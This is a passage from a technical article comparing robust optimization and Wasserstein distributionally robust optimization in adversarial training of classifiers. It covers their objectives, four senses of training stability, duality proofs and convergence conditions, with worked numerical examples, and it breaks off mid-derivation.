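# Distributionally robust optimization and robust optimization in adversarial training: duality, convergence and stability

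## What the two methods optimize, and what "stable training" can mean

Adversarial training fits a machine learning model so that it keeps working when someone tampers slightly with its inputs. The model learns from copies of its training examples, altered in the ways that raise its errors most. The mathematics comes from two branches of optimization theory. Robust optimization (RO) limits how far each example may move, while distributionally robust optimization (DRO) limits or penalizes how far the data as a whole may move. A recurring claim is that DRO trains more stably. Testing that claim requires writing out the two objectives and defining "stable", which has at least four meanings in this literature.

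### Ordinary training and the adversarial example

A model has parameters θ (in a neural network, the weights), and a loss function ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how badly the model predicts the label y from the input x. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

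This objective puts no condition on inputs that are close to the training examples but not among them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took an ImageNet photograph and shifted every pixel value by 0.007, up or down, whichever raised the loss of the image classifier GoogLeNet. This shift corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image and is too small to see. GoogLeNet had labelled the original photograph "panda", but it labelled the altered one "gibbon", as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts. An adversarial example is an input like this one, which the model misclassifies even though it is almost identical to an input the model classifies correctly.

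Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such a small shift matters because its effects add up across inputs. If a model multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m and sums the products, an adversary who moves every input by ε in the worst direction changes the sum by εmn. This change grows with n even though the limit on each input stays at ε. With 10,000 inputs, weights of average size 0.1 and ε = 0.007, the sum moves by 7.

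### A limit on each example

RO writes the adversary into the objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le \varepsilon} \ell(\theta; x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

For each example, the maximum runs over all perturbations δ no larger than ε. The learner then minimizes the average of these worst losses. For images, size is usually measured by the maximum norm, so no pixel may change by more than ε and the allowed region is a small box around the image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the formula as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the worst perturbation for a given network, which is the problem of attacking it. The outer problem is to find parameters that minimize the resulting loss. They also point out that if the worst loss in the box is small, no attack inside the box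 can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so practitioners approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(\theta; x^t, y)\right)$$

The search starts at a random point in the box. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns any pixel that has left the box to it. The method is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and ε = 8, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. Seven steps in one direction move a pixel 14 units, which can take it outside the box, so the projection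 is needed. Training then takes an ordinary gradient step in θ, using the perturbed images in place of the originals, and repeats the process.

PGD reaches a local maximum of the loss, which may not be the global maximum over the box. Much of the argument about stability starts from the gap between the two.

### A limit on the whole distribution

DRO has an older and broader motive than adversarial examples. As Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, describe it, the worry is that the data a model meets in use may differ from the data it learned from, through bad luck in a small sample, a change of circumstances or somebody's malice. Write P̂ for the empirical distribution, which puts weight 1/n on each training example. ERM minimizes the expected loss under P̂. DRO minimizes the expected loss under the worst distribution Q in an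 ambiguity set 𝒫 around P̂:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right]$$

(The supremum, "sup", is the largest value, or the value that the adversary can approach if it cannot quite reach one.)

RO applies the limit ε to each example separately, while DRO sets one limit for the entire data set, which the adversary may divide among the examples as it likes. Staib and Jegelka, in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, call the RO adversary "pointwise" because it perturbs each example independently, and contrast it with one that perturbs all the examples jointly. Suppose that one image lies 1.5 units from the boundary where the model's answer flips, and another lies 10 units away. An RO adversary with ε = 1 can flip neither. A DRO adversary that may move the images 1 unit on average can leave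 the distant one alone and move the near one up to 2 units, which is enough to cross the boundary. The DRO adversary can also split an example, sending part of its weight to one place and part to another, which a pointwise adversary cannot do.

Outside adversarial training, "robust optimization" often means optimizing for the single worst case in a whole uncertainty set, with no average and no training examples. *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhu, Diehl and colleagues, 2020) uses the term this way and correctly describes DRO as less conservative than RO, since an average loss cannot exceed the worst individual loss. The comparison does not carry over to adversarial training, where RO confines each example to its own small neighbourhood.

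### Which distributions the adversary may choose from

The content of a DRO problem lies mostly in its ambiguity set, and three families dominate.

The oldest kind of set is defined by moments, averages such as the mean and the variance. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. A later version, by Delage and Ye, includes every distribution whose mean is close to the estimated mean and whose spread is below a multiple of the estimated spread. But very different distributions can have the same mean and variance. A fair coin that pays +1 or −1 has mean 0 and variance 1, as does the standard normal distribution. Blanchet and colleagues object that such a set therefore contains distributions far from the data, however tight the tolerances,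 so the learner guards against cases that ample data would rule out.

The second family measures how far Q departs from the data in its probabilities. If Q gives weight qᵢ to training example i, where the data give 1/n, then an f-divergence (many authors write φ-divergence) is

$$D_f(Q,\hat P) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n f(n q_i)$$

for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The choice f(s) = (s − 1)² gives the Pearson χ²-divergence, and f(s) = s log s − s + 1 gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Take two examples with weight 0.5 each. If the adversary changes the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, the ratios to the original weights are 1.6 and 0.4, and the χ²-divergence is ½(0.6² + 0.6²) = 0.36. An adversary with a budget of 0.36 would put the extra weight on whichever example has the higher loss. This is a sensible adversary if the concern is, say, a minority group that the model serves badly and that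 may be more common in use than in the training data.

It does not help against the altered panda. A new image has weight zero in the data, so any weight that Q gives it makes the ratio and both of these divergences infinite, and no finite budget admits it. The formula does not include distance between inputs, so a panda with one changed pixel is excluded just as a photograph of a bus would be. The adversary can only reweight points already in the data. Kuhn and colleagues note that some f-divergences, among them total variation and the reversed Kullback–Leibler divergence, stay finite when new points receive weight. For those, the adversary is limited to reweighting only if the ambiguity set has an extra condition that forbids weight outside the data, which authors commonly add.

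The third family, Wasserstein balls, lets the adversary move points. Kuhn and colleagues offer the picture of two piles of sand. A transport plan states how much sand goes from each spot in the first pile to each spot in the second, and moving one unit from z′ to z costs c(z, z′). The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_c(Q,P) = \inf_{M\in\Pi(Q,P)} \mathbb{E}_{(Z,Z')\sim M}\left[c(Z,Z')\right]$$

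Here Π(Q, P) is the set of all plans, each in the form of a joint distribution whose two marginals are Q and P.

For example, let P have weight 0.5 at each of positions 0 and 10 on the number line, and let Q have weight 0.5 at position 1, 0.3 at position 10 and 0.2 at position 12. With distance as the cost, the lowest-cost plan moves the 0.5 at position 0 to position 1 (cost 0.5), leaves 0.3 at position 10, and moves the other 0.2 from 10 to 12 (cost 0.4), so the Wasserstein distance is 0.9. The definition takes the minimum because other plans can cost much more. Sending everything at 0 to positions 10 and 12 and everything at 10 to position 1 would cost 9.9. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P is infinite because P has no weight at positions 1 and 12. As these positions move towards 0 and 10, the Wasserstein distance shrinks continuously to zero, but the divergence stays infinite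 until both positions get there.

Two conventions matter when comparing papers. First, *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) typically uses squared distance as the cost, so the example above has a total cost of 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.3. Staib and Jegelka take a root at the end, which puts the budget back in units of distance. With squared distance, a budget of 0.5 in their convention equals a budget of 0.25 in the first. Second, the adversary in these papers normally cannot change labels, because the cost of changing one is set to infinity. The loss for an altered image of a panda is therefore still computed with the label "panda".

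### A fixed budget or a fixed price

Constrained DRO gives the adversary a transport budget ρ and admits every Q with W(Q, P̂) ≤ ρ. Penalized DRO sets no limit and charges a price γ for each unit of moving cost:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q} \; \left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; Z)] - \gamma\, W_c(Q,\hat P)\right\}$$

where Z stands for an input together with its label. With the shared budget gone, nothing ties the examples to one another, and by a duality formula the problem separates into one small problem per example. The loss for a single example z₀ becomes the robust surrogate

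$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0) = \sup_z \left\{\ell(\theta; z) - \gamma\, c(z,z_0)\right\}$$

and the learner minimizes its average over the training set, much as in ERM.

A perturbation budget and a penalty on perturbations can control the same quantity for a fixed model, but they behave differently during training, when the model keeps changing. Suppose there are two examples, the transport cost is squared distance, and the loss rises linearly as each input moves in its worst direction, by 1 per unit of distance for the first example and by 7 for the second. Later in training the model has become flatter, and the slopes are 1 and 2.

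| Adversary | Limit or price | How far it moves the two inputs, slopes 1 and 7 | Slopes 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RO | ε = 0.5 for each example | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Constrained DRO | ρ = 0.25 on average | 0.1 and 0.7 | 0.32 and 0.63 |
| Penalized DRO | γ = 5 per unit of cost | 0.1 and 0.7 | 0.1 and 0.2 |

At first the two DRO adversaries make identical moves, concentrated on the vulnerable example. The penalized adversary maximizes slope × d − 5d², so it moves a distance d equal to one tenth of the slope. Once the model is flatter, the constrained adversary still uses its whole budget, but the penalized adversary uses only a tenth as much as before, because moving farther would increase the penalty more than the loss.

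So the strength of the attack under a fixed penalty depends on training and cannot be set in advance. Staib and Jegelka criticize the penalized form because no closed formula gives the penalty for a desired level of robustness. Sinha and colleagues deliberately accept this loss of control because a large enough penalty makes the inner problem easy when the loss is smooth. Both points are right, but they make the methods hard to compare. If a penalized run looks more stable than an RO run, one possible reason is that its attack is weaker.

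### Four things that "stable" can mean

The first meaning concerns whether the training procedure can solve the inner problem of finding the worst perturbation. The learner computes its gradient at whatever perturbation the attack returns. If that perturbation is far from the worst one, the result is not the gradient of the stated objective. Even with the right perturbation, using the gradient at the worst input as the gradient of the worst-case loss needs a justification. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, but they concede that its assumptions fail for their networks, because the networks contain units that are not differentiable everywhere and the attack only approximates the worst perturbation.

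Stable training can also mean that the parameters in the outer problem settle down instead of oscillating. Stability in the first sense does not guarantee this. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and the loss θδ, where the adversary picks δ between −1 and 1. The worst choice is δ = 1 for positive θ and δ = −1 for negative θ, so the worst-case loss is |θ|, which has a kink at zero. With gradient steps of 0.1 starting at θ = 0.05, the parameter alternates between 0.05 and −0.05 indefinitely, even though the adversary solves its problem exactly every time. Shrinking the steps would stop the oscillation. If the limit on δ is replaced by a penalty of δ², the worst-case loss becomes θ²/4, which has no kink, and the same step size brings θ closer to zero by 5% each time. This is the intuition for expecting penalized DRO to train more stably, though a one-parameter example does not prove that the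 same holds for a network.

Training can also converge without making the model robust. If the attack returns every input unchanged, RO becomes ERM, whose iterates may converge to a model with no robustness. For the same reason, a smoothly falling adversarial training loss may mean that the model has improved or that the attack has stopped finding the bad perturbations. Sinha and colleagues say in a single sentence that RO's model-fitting may not converge and that its attack may miss the worst perturbations, but these are separate problems.

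In learning theory, however, "stability" usually refers to how much the learned model depends on any one training example. One can measure this by training on a data set, replacing one example, training again, and comparing the two models' losses on the same input. If the difference is always small, no single example has much influence on the model, and its performance on training data is a fair guide to its performance on new data. The strictest common version is called uniform stability. Stability in this sense bears on overfitting and is separate from convergence, since a procedure can converge smoothly on both data sets and still produce two quite different models.

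Finally, "stable" can describe a trained model whose loss changes little when its input changes slightly. GoogLeNet was not stable in this sense on the panda image. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban use "local stability" this way in the title of their 2015 paper on neural nets and robust optimization, which Mądry and colleagues cite as an earlier treatment of the same min-max problem. This kind of stability can be measured on a finished network without knowing how training went, and an unsteady training run may still produce a network that has it. RO and DRO both aim for it, since their objectives penalize losses that rise when inputs move. Finding it in a DRO model is evidence that the objective worked as intended, but doesn't show whether training was steadier than under RO.

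## Proofs that link the two problems: duality and the case where they coincide

The constrained DRO adversary has to search over every distribution within the allowed distance of the data, which no computer can do directly. A duality theorem replaces this search with the same per-example problems as in penalized DRO, plus a search for the right penalty weight. The theorem makes DRO usable with neural networks and shows how the DRO adversary relates to the RO adversary.

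### From a shared budget to a price

Fix the model and write ℓ(z) for its loss on an example z. With n training examples, a transport plan (also called a coupling) amounts to n distributions Q₁, …, Qₙ, where Qᵢ describes where the weight of example zᵢ ends up. The adversary's distribution Q is their average. The largest expected loss that a budget ρ can buy is then

$$V(\rho) = \sup_{Q_1,\dots,Q_n}\left\{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{Q_i}[\ell(Z)] \;:\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{Q_i}[c(Z,z_i)]\le\rho\right\}$$

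The examples interact only through the budget. To separate them, take any price γ ≥ 0 and credit the adversary with γ for each unit of budget left unspent. A plan that keeps within the budget has nothing to lose from this, so its expected loss is at most

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{Q_i}[\ell(Z)] + \gamma\left(\rho-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{Q_i}[c(Z,z_i)]\right) = \gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{Q_i}\left[\ell(Z)-\gamma\, c(Z,z_i)\right]$$

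On the right-hand side, each Qᵢ appears in a term of its own. An average over Qᵢ cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, and the adversary can get as close to that value as it likes by putting all of Qᵢ on a single well-chosen point. The supremum over plans of the average is therefore the average of the suprema. This is the exchange of supremum and expectation, and each supremum is the robust surrogate φ_γ(zᵢ). Hence, for every price,

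$$V(\rho)\le \gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(z_i)$$

This inequality is called weak duality. Strong duality is the claim that the best price turns it into an equality. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove it by studying V as a function of the budget. Suppose one plan costs ρ₁ and another costs ρ₂. The adversary can apply each of them to half of every example's weight, which costs (ρ₁ + ρ₂)/2 and achieves the average of the two expected losses. So V is concave, however irregular the loss is. A concave curve is the lower edge of all the straight lines that lie on or above it. The lowest such line with slope γ meets the vertical axis at the largest value of V(ρ) − γρ, which is the value of penalized DRO at price γ, or the average robust surrogate. Reading the lines off at the budget ρ gives

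$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)] = \min_{\gamma\ge0}\left\{\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(z_i)\right\}$$

The best price is the slope of V at ρ, that is, the extra loss the adversary could cause with a little more budget.

The proof depends on the adversary being able to split an example's weight between locations. Take one data point at 0, a loss that is 1 at distance 2 or more and 0 closer in, and a cost equal to the distance moved. With a budget of 1, an adversary that must move the whole point achieves nothing, because it needs a budget of 2, but one that can split the point moves half the weight to distance 2, for an expected loss of 0.5. In the dual, the robust surrogate is max(0, 1 − 2γ), and the minimum of γ + max(0, 1 − 2γ) is also 0.5, at γ = ½. Without splitting, V would be a step function and the equality would fail.

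With many training examples, splitting an example's weight between positions makes little difference. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, prove that robust optimization problems can approximate Wasserstein DRO on a finite data set to any accuracy. The approximation is exact when the objective is concave in the data, because moving split weight to its average position then never lowers the loss. In the simplified form of the result that Staib and Jegelka use, the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance and no point moves farther than D. Forbidding splits then lowers the loss the adversary can achieve by at most LD/n, where n is the number of training examples. With LD = 10 and 50,000 examples, this bound is 0.0002.

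For the learner, the theorem turns a minimization against a maximizing adversary over distributions into a joint minimization over the model and the price:

$$\min_{\theta,\;\gamma\ge0}\;\left\{\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)\right\}$$

Penalized DRO drops the first term and keeps γ fixed. To hold the budget fixed instead, the learner has to adjust γ as the model changes.

Both versions require computing φ_γ, which is a maximization over inputs. The weak-duality bound holds for any γ, but only if φ_γ is the true maximum. A gradient search that stops short of the maximum underestimates φ_γ, so the computed bound may be lower than the loss it is supposed to bound.

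### Conditions, and the cost that locks the label

Zhang and colleagues require only mild conditions. The loss must be measurable, and its average on the data must not be minus infinity. The cost must be measurable, nonnegative, and zero when a point does not move, and the budget must be positive. They also require that the supremum and expectation can be exchanged, a condition they call the interchangeability principle. This principle always holds for a finite training set. A continuous data distribution raises questions of measurability, because one has to choose a near-worst point for infinitely many examples at once, but the principle still holds on complete separable metric spaces, which include Euclidean space.

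The theorem does not require a convex or concave loss, which matters for neural networks. Several earlier proofs required special structure. The one by Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, for instance, covers losses that are piecewise concave in the data. Blanchet and Murthy, and Gao and Kleywegt, removed that restriction with longer arguments. In their survey, Kuhn and colleagues adopt the proof by Zhang and colleagues. The result is now routine enough that *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024) quotes it in an appendix, next to a counterpart for a regularized version of Wasserstein DRO.

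The budget has to be positive because the equality can fail at zero. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a single data point at 0 and a loss that is 0 there and 1 everywhere else. The adversary can achieve a loss of only 0 with no budget and 1 with any positive budget, but the dual formula gives 1 even at ρ = 0. The equality fails in the same way for a classifier scored by its error rate when a correctly labelled example lies exactly on the decision boundary.

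The theorem also has to allow for the infinite cost of changing a label, which Sinha and colleagues write as

$$c\big((x,y),(x_0,y_0)\big)=c_x(x,x_0)+\infty\cdot\mathbf{1}\{y\ne y_0\}$$

where the last factor is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they agree. In the robust surrogate, the supremum then runs over inputs x with the label held at y₀. Sinha and colleagues state their main duality result for finite, continuous costs and treat the locked label as an extension. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues covers it directly, since they allow infinite costs. They also adopt the convention that zero times infinity is infinity, so the label stays locked even when the price is zero.

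### The distance at which DRO becomes RO

Like RO, the robust surrogate in this theorem takes a worst case for each example, but it penalizes the distance the adversary moves instead of setting a limit on it. Calling RO the dual of DRO on the basis of this theorem is therefore imprecise. DRO coincides with RO exactly when it measures distance in another way.

The p-Wasserstein distance charges the p-th power of the distance moved and takes the p-th root of the average:

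$$W_p(Q,\hat P)=\inf_{M\in\Pi(Q,\hat P)}\left(\mathbb{E}_M\left[d(Z,Z')^p\right]\right)^{1/p}$$

As p grows, the longest moves dominate. If half the weight moves 1 unit and half moves 3 units, this average is 2 for p = 1, about 2.24 for p = 2 and about 2.80 for p = 10. In the limit p = ∞ it is 3, the longest distance any of the weight travels. A budget of ε on the ∞-Wasserstein distance therefore means that no part of any example may move farther than ε. Saving on one example no longer allows a longer move for another, so the best the adversary can do is send each example to the worst point in its own neighbourhood. The result is the RO objective:

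$$\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{d(z,z_i)\le\varepsilon}\ell(z)$$

Staib and Jegelka state this equality, and Zhang and colleagues prove it for complete separable spaces with a finite, continuous cost function. They also give a counterexample to show that it can fail without such conditions. The data lie evenly along the left edge of a square, and an unusual metric puts each data point more than 101 from every point on the right edge. The point straight across is 102 away, and points slightly above or below that one are closer, with distances that get arbitrarily near 101. The distance between the two edges as distributions is therefore exactly 101, but no data point can reach the right edge by moving 101 or less. This problem does not arise with a finite training set.

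Because the label cost is infinite, the version of the theorem that requires a finite, continuous cost does not formally apply to adversarial training with locked labels, but the main duality theorem does. If the cost is 0 for moving an input by up to ε with its label unchanged, and infinite for everything else, the robust surrogate is the worst loss in the neighbourhood for every γ ≥ 0. Setting γ = 0 removes the term γρ, and the dual formula becomes the RO objective.

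### Duality for convex problems

Another duality theorem concerns robust optimization in the broad sense, in which a decision-maker prepares for the single worst case in an uncertainty set. Zhen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2021) call this theorem "primal worst equals dual best" in *Mathematical Foundations of Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

Every convex minimization problem has a dual maximization problem, whose value never exceeds the minimum and usually equals it. When the problem contains an uncertain quantity u, the decision-maker solves the "primal worst" problem, minimizing against the worst u. The "dual best" problem takes the dual for a fixed u and then maximizes over u as well. For example, suppose the problem is to minimize x subject to x ≥ u, where u can be anything between 1 and 2. In the primal worst problem, the worst case is u = 2, so the minimum is x = 2. In the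 dual best problem, the dual for fixed u has the value u, and maximizing over u also gives 2.

The theorem requires much more structure than Wasserstein duality does. The objective and constraints must be convex in the decision and concave in the uncertain quantity, which must lie in a convex set. A regularity condition must also hold. For example, it is enough that the uncertainty set is bounded and that some decision satisfies every constraint with some slack (a strict Slater point).

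Conditions of this sort are easy to violate by accident, even in ordinary convex duality. Zhen and colleagues give the example of minimizing e^(−x₁) subject to x₁²/x₂ ≤ 0 with x₂ ≥ 0. The constraint forces x₁ = 0, so the minimum is 1, but the dual value is 0. Replacing the constraint with the equivalent x₁ = 0, x₂ ≥ 0 closes the duality gap.

DRO comes under this theory because the dual of a worst-case expectation is itself a robust problem. Suppose the adversary may choose any distribution under which the average of some function h is at most μ. The dual problem is

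$$\min_{\alpha,\;\beta\ge0}\;\alpha+\beta\mu\quad\text{such that}\quad \ell(z)\le\alpha+\beta\,h(z)\ \text{ for every } z$$

The constraint must hold for every possible z, so z acts as the uncertain quantity. Suppose there is one data point z₀ and h(z) is the transport cost of moving it to z. Then μ is the bound on transport cost, β is the multiplier on that bound, and the smallest permitted α is the robust surrogate, so the problem is the Wasserstein dual for a single example. Earlier versions of the "primal worst equals dual best" result assumed bounded uncertainty sets. Zhen and colleagues extended it to unbounded sets because the robust problems that come from DRO often have them.

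For balls around a finite data set, the worst-case problem can be written as either of two finite convex programs. One finds a worst-case distribution, and the other can be combined with the learner's minimization. These programs generalize earlier results for p = 1 and for p = ∞, the case that coincides with RO. Both require the loss to be the maximum of finitely many functions that are concave in the data. Any continuous function on a closed and bounded region can be approximated in this form, but a neural network may need an extremely large number of pieces. A neural network's loss is also not convex in θ, so the theory does not cover the learner's side of the problem.

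### The same budget gives DRO the stronger adversary

When the two methods differ, the order of their values is fixed. Let the cost be the distance moved and set ρ = ε. The RO adversary moves every example by at most ε, so the average move is at most ε, and the distribution it produces lies inside the DRO adversary's ambiguity set. The DRO adversary can copy it or do better. So for every model θ,

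$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{d(z,z_i)\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;z)\;\le\;\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]$$

With squared distance as the cost, the matching budget is ρ = ε². Staib and Jegelka prove the inequality for every p-Wasserstein distance. It also applies to trained models. The model that minimizes the DRO objective has an RO value no higher than its DRO value, so the minimum RO value is no higher than the minimum DRO value.

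To illustrate the size of the difference, suppose the data points are 1 and 7, the loss is z²/2, and the transport cost is the squared distance, with ε = ρ = 1.

| Objective | Where the points end up | Average squared move | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1 and 7 | 0 | 12.5 |
| RO | 2 and 8 | 1 | 17 |
| Constrained DRO | 1.2 and 8.4 | 1 | 18 |

The RO adversary moves both points outward by 1, for losses of 2 and 32. The DRO adversary moves the point at 1 much less, because the loss is nearly flat there, and the point at 7 more, because the loss is steep there. Its squared moves are 0.04 and 1.96, which average to 1, and its losses are 0.72 and 35.28.

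The dual formula confirms that no other plan does better, including one that splits the points. For a data point z₀ and a price γ above ½, the expression z²/2 − γ(z − z₀)² is largest at z = 2γz₀/(2γ − 1), and its value there is γz₀²/(2γ − 1). The average of z₀² over the data is 25, so the task is to minimize

$$\gamma+\frac{25\,\gamma}{2\gamma-1}$$

The minimum is at γ = 3. The surrogates are then 0.6 and 29.4, which average 15, and adding γρ = 3 gives 18. At this γ, each point moves to 1.2 times its original value, which gives the positions in the table. Other values of γ give valid but looser upper bounds, such as 18.67 at γ = 2 and 18.89 at γ = 5.

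For other budgets with ρ = ε², the RO value is 12.5 + 4ε + ε²/2 and the DRO value is 12.5 + 5ε + ε²/2. The slopes of the loss at the two data points are 1 and 7, with mean 4 and root mean square 5, so the two values differ only in how the slopes are averaged. Kuhn and colleagues prove a related bound for differentiable losses under suitable conditions. For small budgets on the 2-Wasserstein distance, the worst-case loss exceeds the ordinary loss by at most the radius times the root mean square of the gradient norms, apart from terms that shrink faster than the radius. A root mean square is never smaller than a mean, which is consistent with the DRO value being at least as large as the RO value, and the gap widens as the slopes become more unequal.

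The choice of cost function can make the gap infinite. If the budget limits the average distance moved rather than the average squared distance, the same adversary can move a tiny share s of the weight by 1/s. This move uses the whole budget of 1 and contributes about 1/(2s) to the average loss. As s shrinks, that contribution grows without limit, while the RO value stays at 17.

Staib and Jegelka see a benefit in the stronger adversary. If the true distribution lies within ε₁ of the training data, then a bound on the DRO loss at radius ε₁ + ε₂ also bounds the RO loss at radius ε₂ on the true distribution, not just on the training examples. This follows from the triangle inequality, which does not show how many examples are needed to make ε₁ small enough to be useful.

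In optimization, replacing many separate limits with one limit on their average is called a relaxation, and relaxed problems are often easier to solve. Here the relaxation loosens the limits on the adversary, so the learner has a higher loss to minimize. It doesn't automatically make the computation easier, because duality lets the adversary's problem be solved separately for each example, which RO already allows. For a neural network, the loss minus the transport cost can have many local maxima, just as the loss can inside the RO box. If the loss is smooth, a large enough multiplier on the transport cost removes them, but duality doesn't require or guarantee smoothness.

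### Linear models and convex losses

For linear models the inner problem has an exact solution under both methods. Take logistic regression with labels y = ±1 and loss log(1 + exp(−yθᵀx)), and lock the labels. A perturbation of size ε changes θᵀx by at most ε‖θ‖\*, where the dual norm ‖θ‖\* is the largest change that a perturbation of size 1 can cause. If size means the maximum norm, ‖θ‖\* is the sum of the absolute weights. This sum is what makes small shifts add up in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument. The RO objective is

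$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\left(1+\exp\left(-y_i\theta^\top x_i+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\right)\right)$$

For constrained DRO with distance as the cost, consider the robust surrogate. The logistic loss never rises by more than ‖θ‖\* per unit of distance. If γ is at least ‖θ‖\*, moving never pays, and the surrogate equals the ordinary loss. If γ is lower, moving far enough in the worst direction pays without limit, and the surrogate is infinite. The best price is therefore exactly ‖θ‖\*, and the DRO objective becomes

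$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\left(1+\exp\left(-y_i\theta^\top x_i\right)\right)+\rho\|\theta\|_*$$

This is regularized ERM, ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the weights. Kuhn and colleagues state more generally that, for any p-Wasserstein ball, the worst-case expected loss is at most the ordinary loss plus the radius times the loss's greatest rate of change. The bound is exact for linear losses and, when p = 1, for convex losses with a bounded rate of change.

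RO puts the norm inside the loss and DRO puts it outside, which can change the loss substantially. Suppose ‖θ‖\* = 1, ε = ρ = 1, and two examples have yθᵀx equal to 0 and 5. Their average loss is 0.35 under ERM, 0.67 under RO and 1.35 under DRO. RO raises the second example's loss only from 0.007 to 0.018, because the example is still correctly classified by a wide margin after a move of 1. The DRO adversary can get arbitrarily close to 1.35 by moving a tiny share of the weight extremely far in the worst direction. Guarding against such moves is sensible when extreme outliers are a concern, but the resulting points look nothing like the altered panda, and the adversary cannot move images that far if their pixel values have a fixed range.

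Both objectives are convex in θ, so every local minimum is global and standard convex solvers find it reliably. For these models DRO converges no better than RO, and choosing between them means choosing which loss to minimize. Sinha and colleagues note that the reduction to regularized ERM works only for a limited class of convex losses and costs, and that RO is tractable only for specially structured losses, such as a simple convex function of a linear one; deep networks belong to neither class.

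## Proofs of convergence when the adversary pays a fixed price

Duality reduces the penalized adversary's problem to a separate search over inputs for each training example. For a deep network, that search can have many local maxima. Sinha and colleagues show that it has only one if the penalty for moving an input curves more sharply than the loss. Under the same condition, the learner's objective is smooth and stochastic gradient descent has a convergence guarantee. This is the main theoretical reason to expect penalized DRO to train more stably than RO.

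### A price that outweighs the curvature of the loss

Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most L per unit of distance (in the usual phrase, it is L-Lipschitz). Suppose also that the moving cost c curves upward at least as fast as half the squared Euclidean distance. Then for any two inputs z and z′, with the model fixed and g standing for the gradient of ℓ(z) − γc(z, z₀) at z,

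$$\ell(z')-\gamma c(z',z_0)\;\le\;\ell(z)-\gamma c(z,z_0)+\langle g,\,z'-z\rangle-\frac{\gamma-L}{2}\|z'-z\|^2$$

If γ exceeds L, the last term makes the right-hand side curve downward in every direction. The adversary's objective is then strongly concave, so it has a single maximum, which gradient ascent finds quickly from any starting point.

The threshold depends on how the cost is defined. The squared distance has twice the curvature of half the squared distance, so γ > L/2 is enough when the cost is the squared distance. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) states the condition in that form. The formulas below use half the squared distance unless otherwise noted.

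The ascent converges faster when γ exceeds L by a larger margin. With step size 1/γ, each step replaces z by z₀ + ∇ℓ(z)/γ. Since the gradient ∇ℓ changes by at most L per unit of distance, each step multiplies the distance to the maximum by at most L/γ. At γ = 2L, the distance at least halves with each step, so the 15 steps that Sinha and colleagues use leave at most about 0.003% of it. At γ = 1.01L, 15 steps may leave 86%.

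If the loss has kinks in the input, no price γ is high enough to guarantee that the adversary's problem has a single maximum. A ReLU outputs max(0, t), so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 0. Two ReLUs can produce the loss |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z). For a data point at 0, the adversary maximizes |z| − γz², which has two maxima, at 1/(2γ) and −1/(2γ), however large γ is. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend smooth units such as the exponential linear unit, which outputs t for positive t and eᵗ − 1 for negative t.

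The cost must also curve in every direction, which rules out the squared maximum norm, because once one pixel has moved by 1, moving a second pixel by up to 1 adds nothing. Sinha and colleagues offer only a heuristic for this case, so their theorem does not cover the perturbations most common in image research, where every pixel may shift a little.

### Why the learner's objective becomes smooth

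Write z\*(θ) for the worst perturbed input when the model has parameters θ. A small change in θ affects the robust surrogate directly, by changing the loss at z\*, and indirectly, by moving z\*. The indirect effect vanishes to first order because the adversary's objective is flat at its maximum. So

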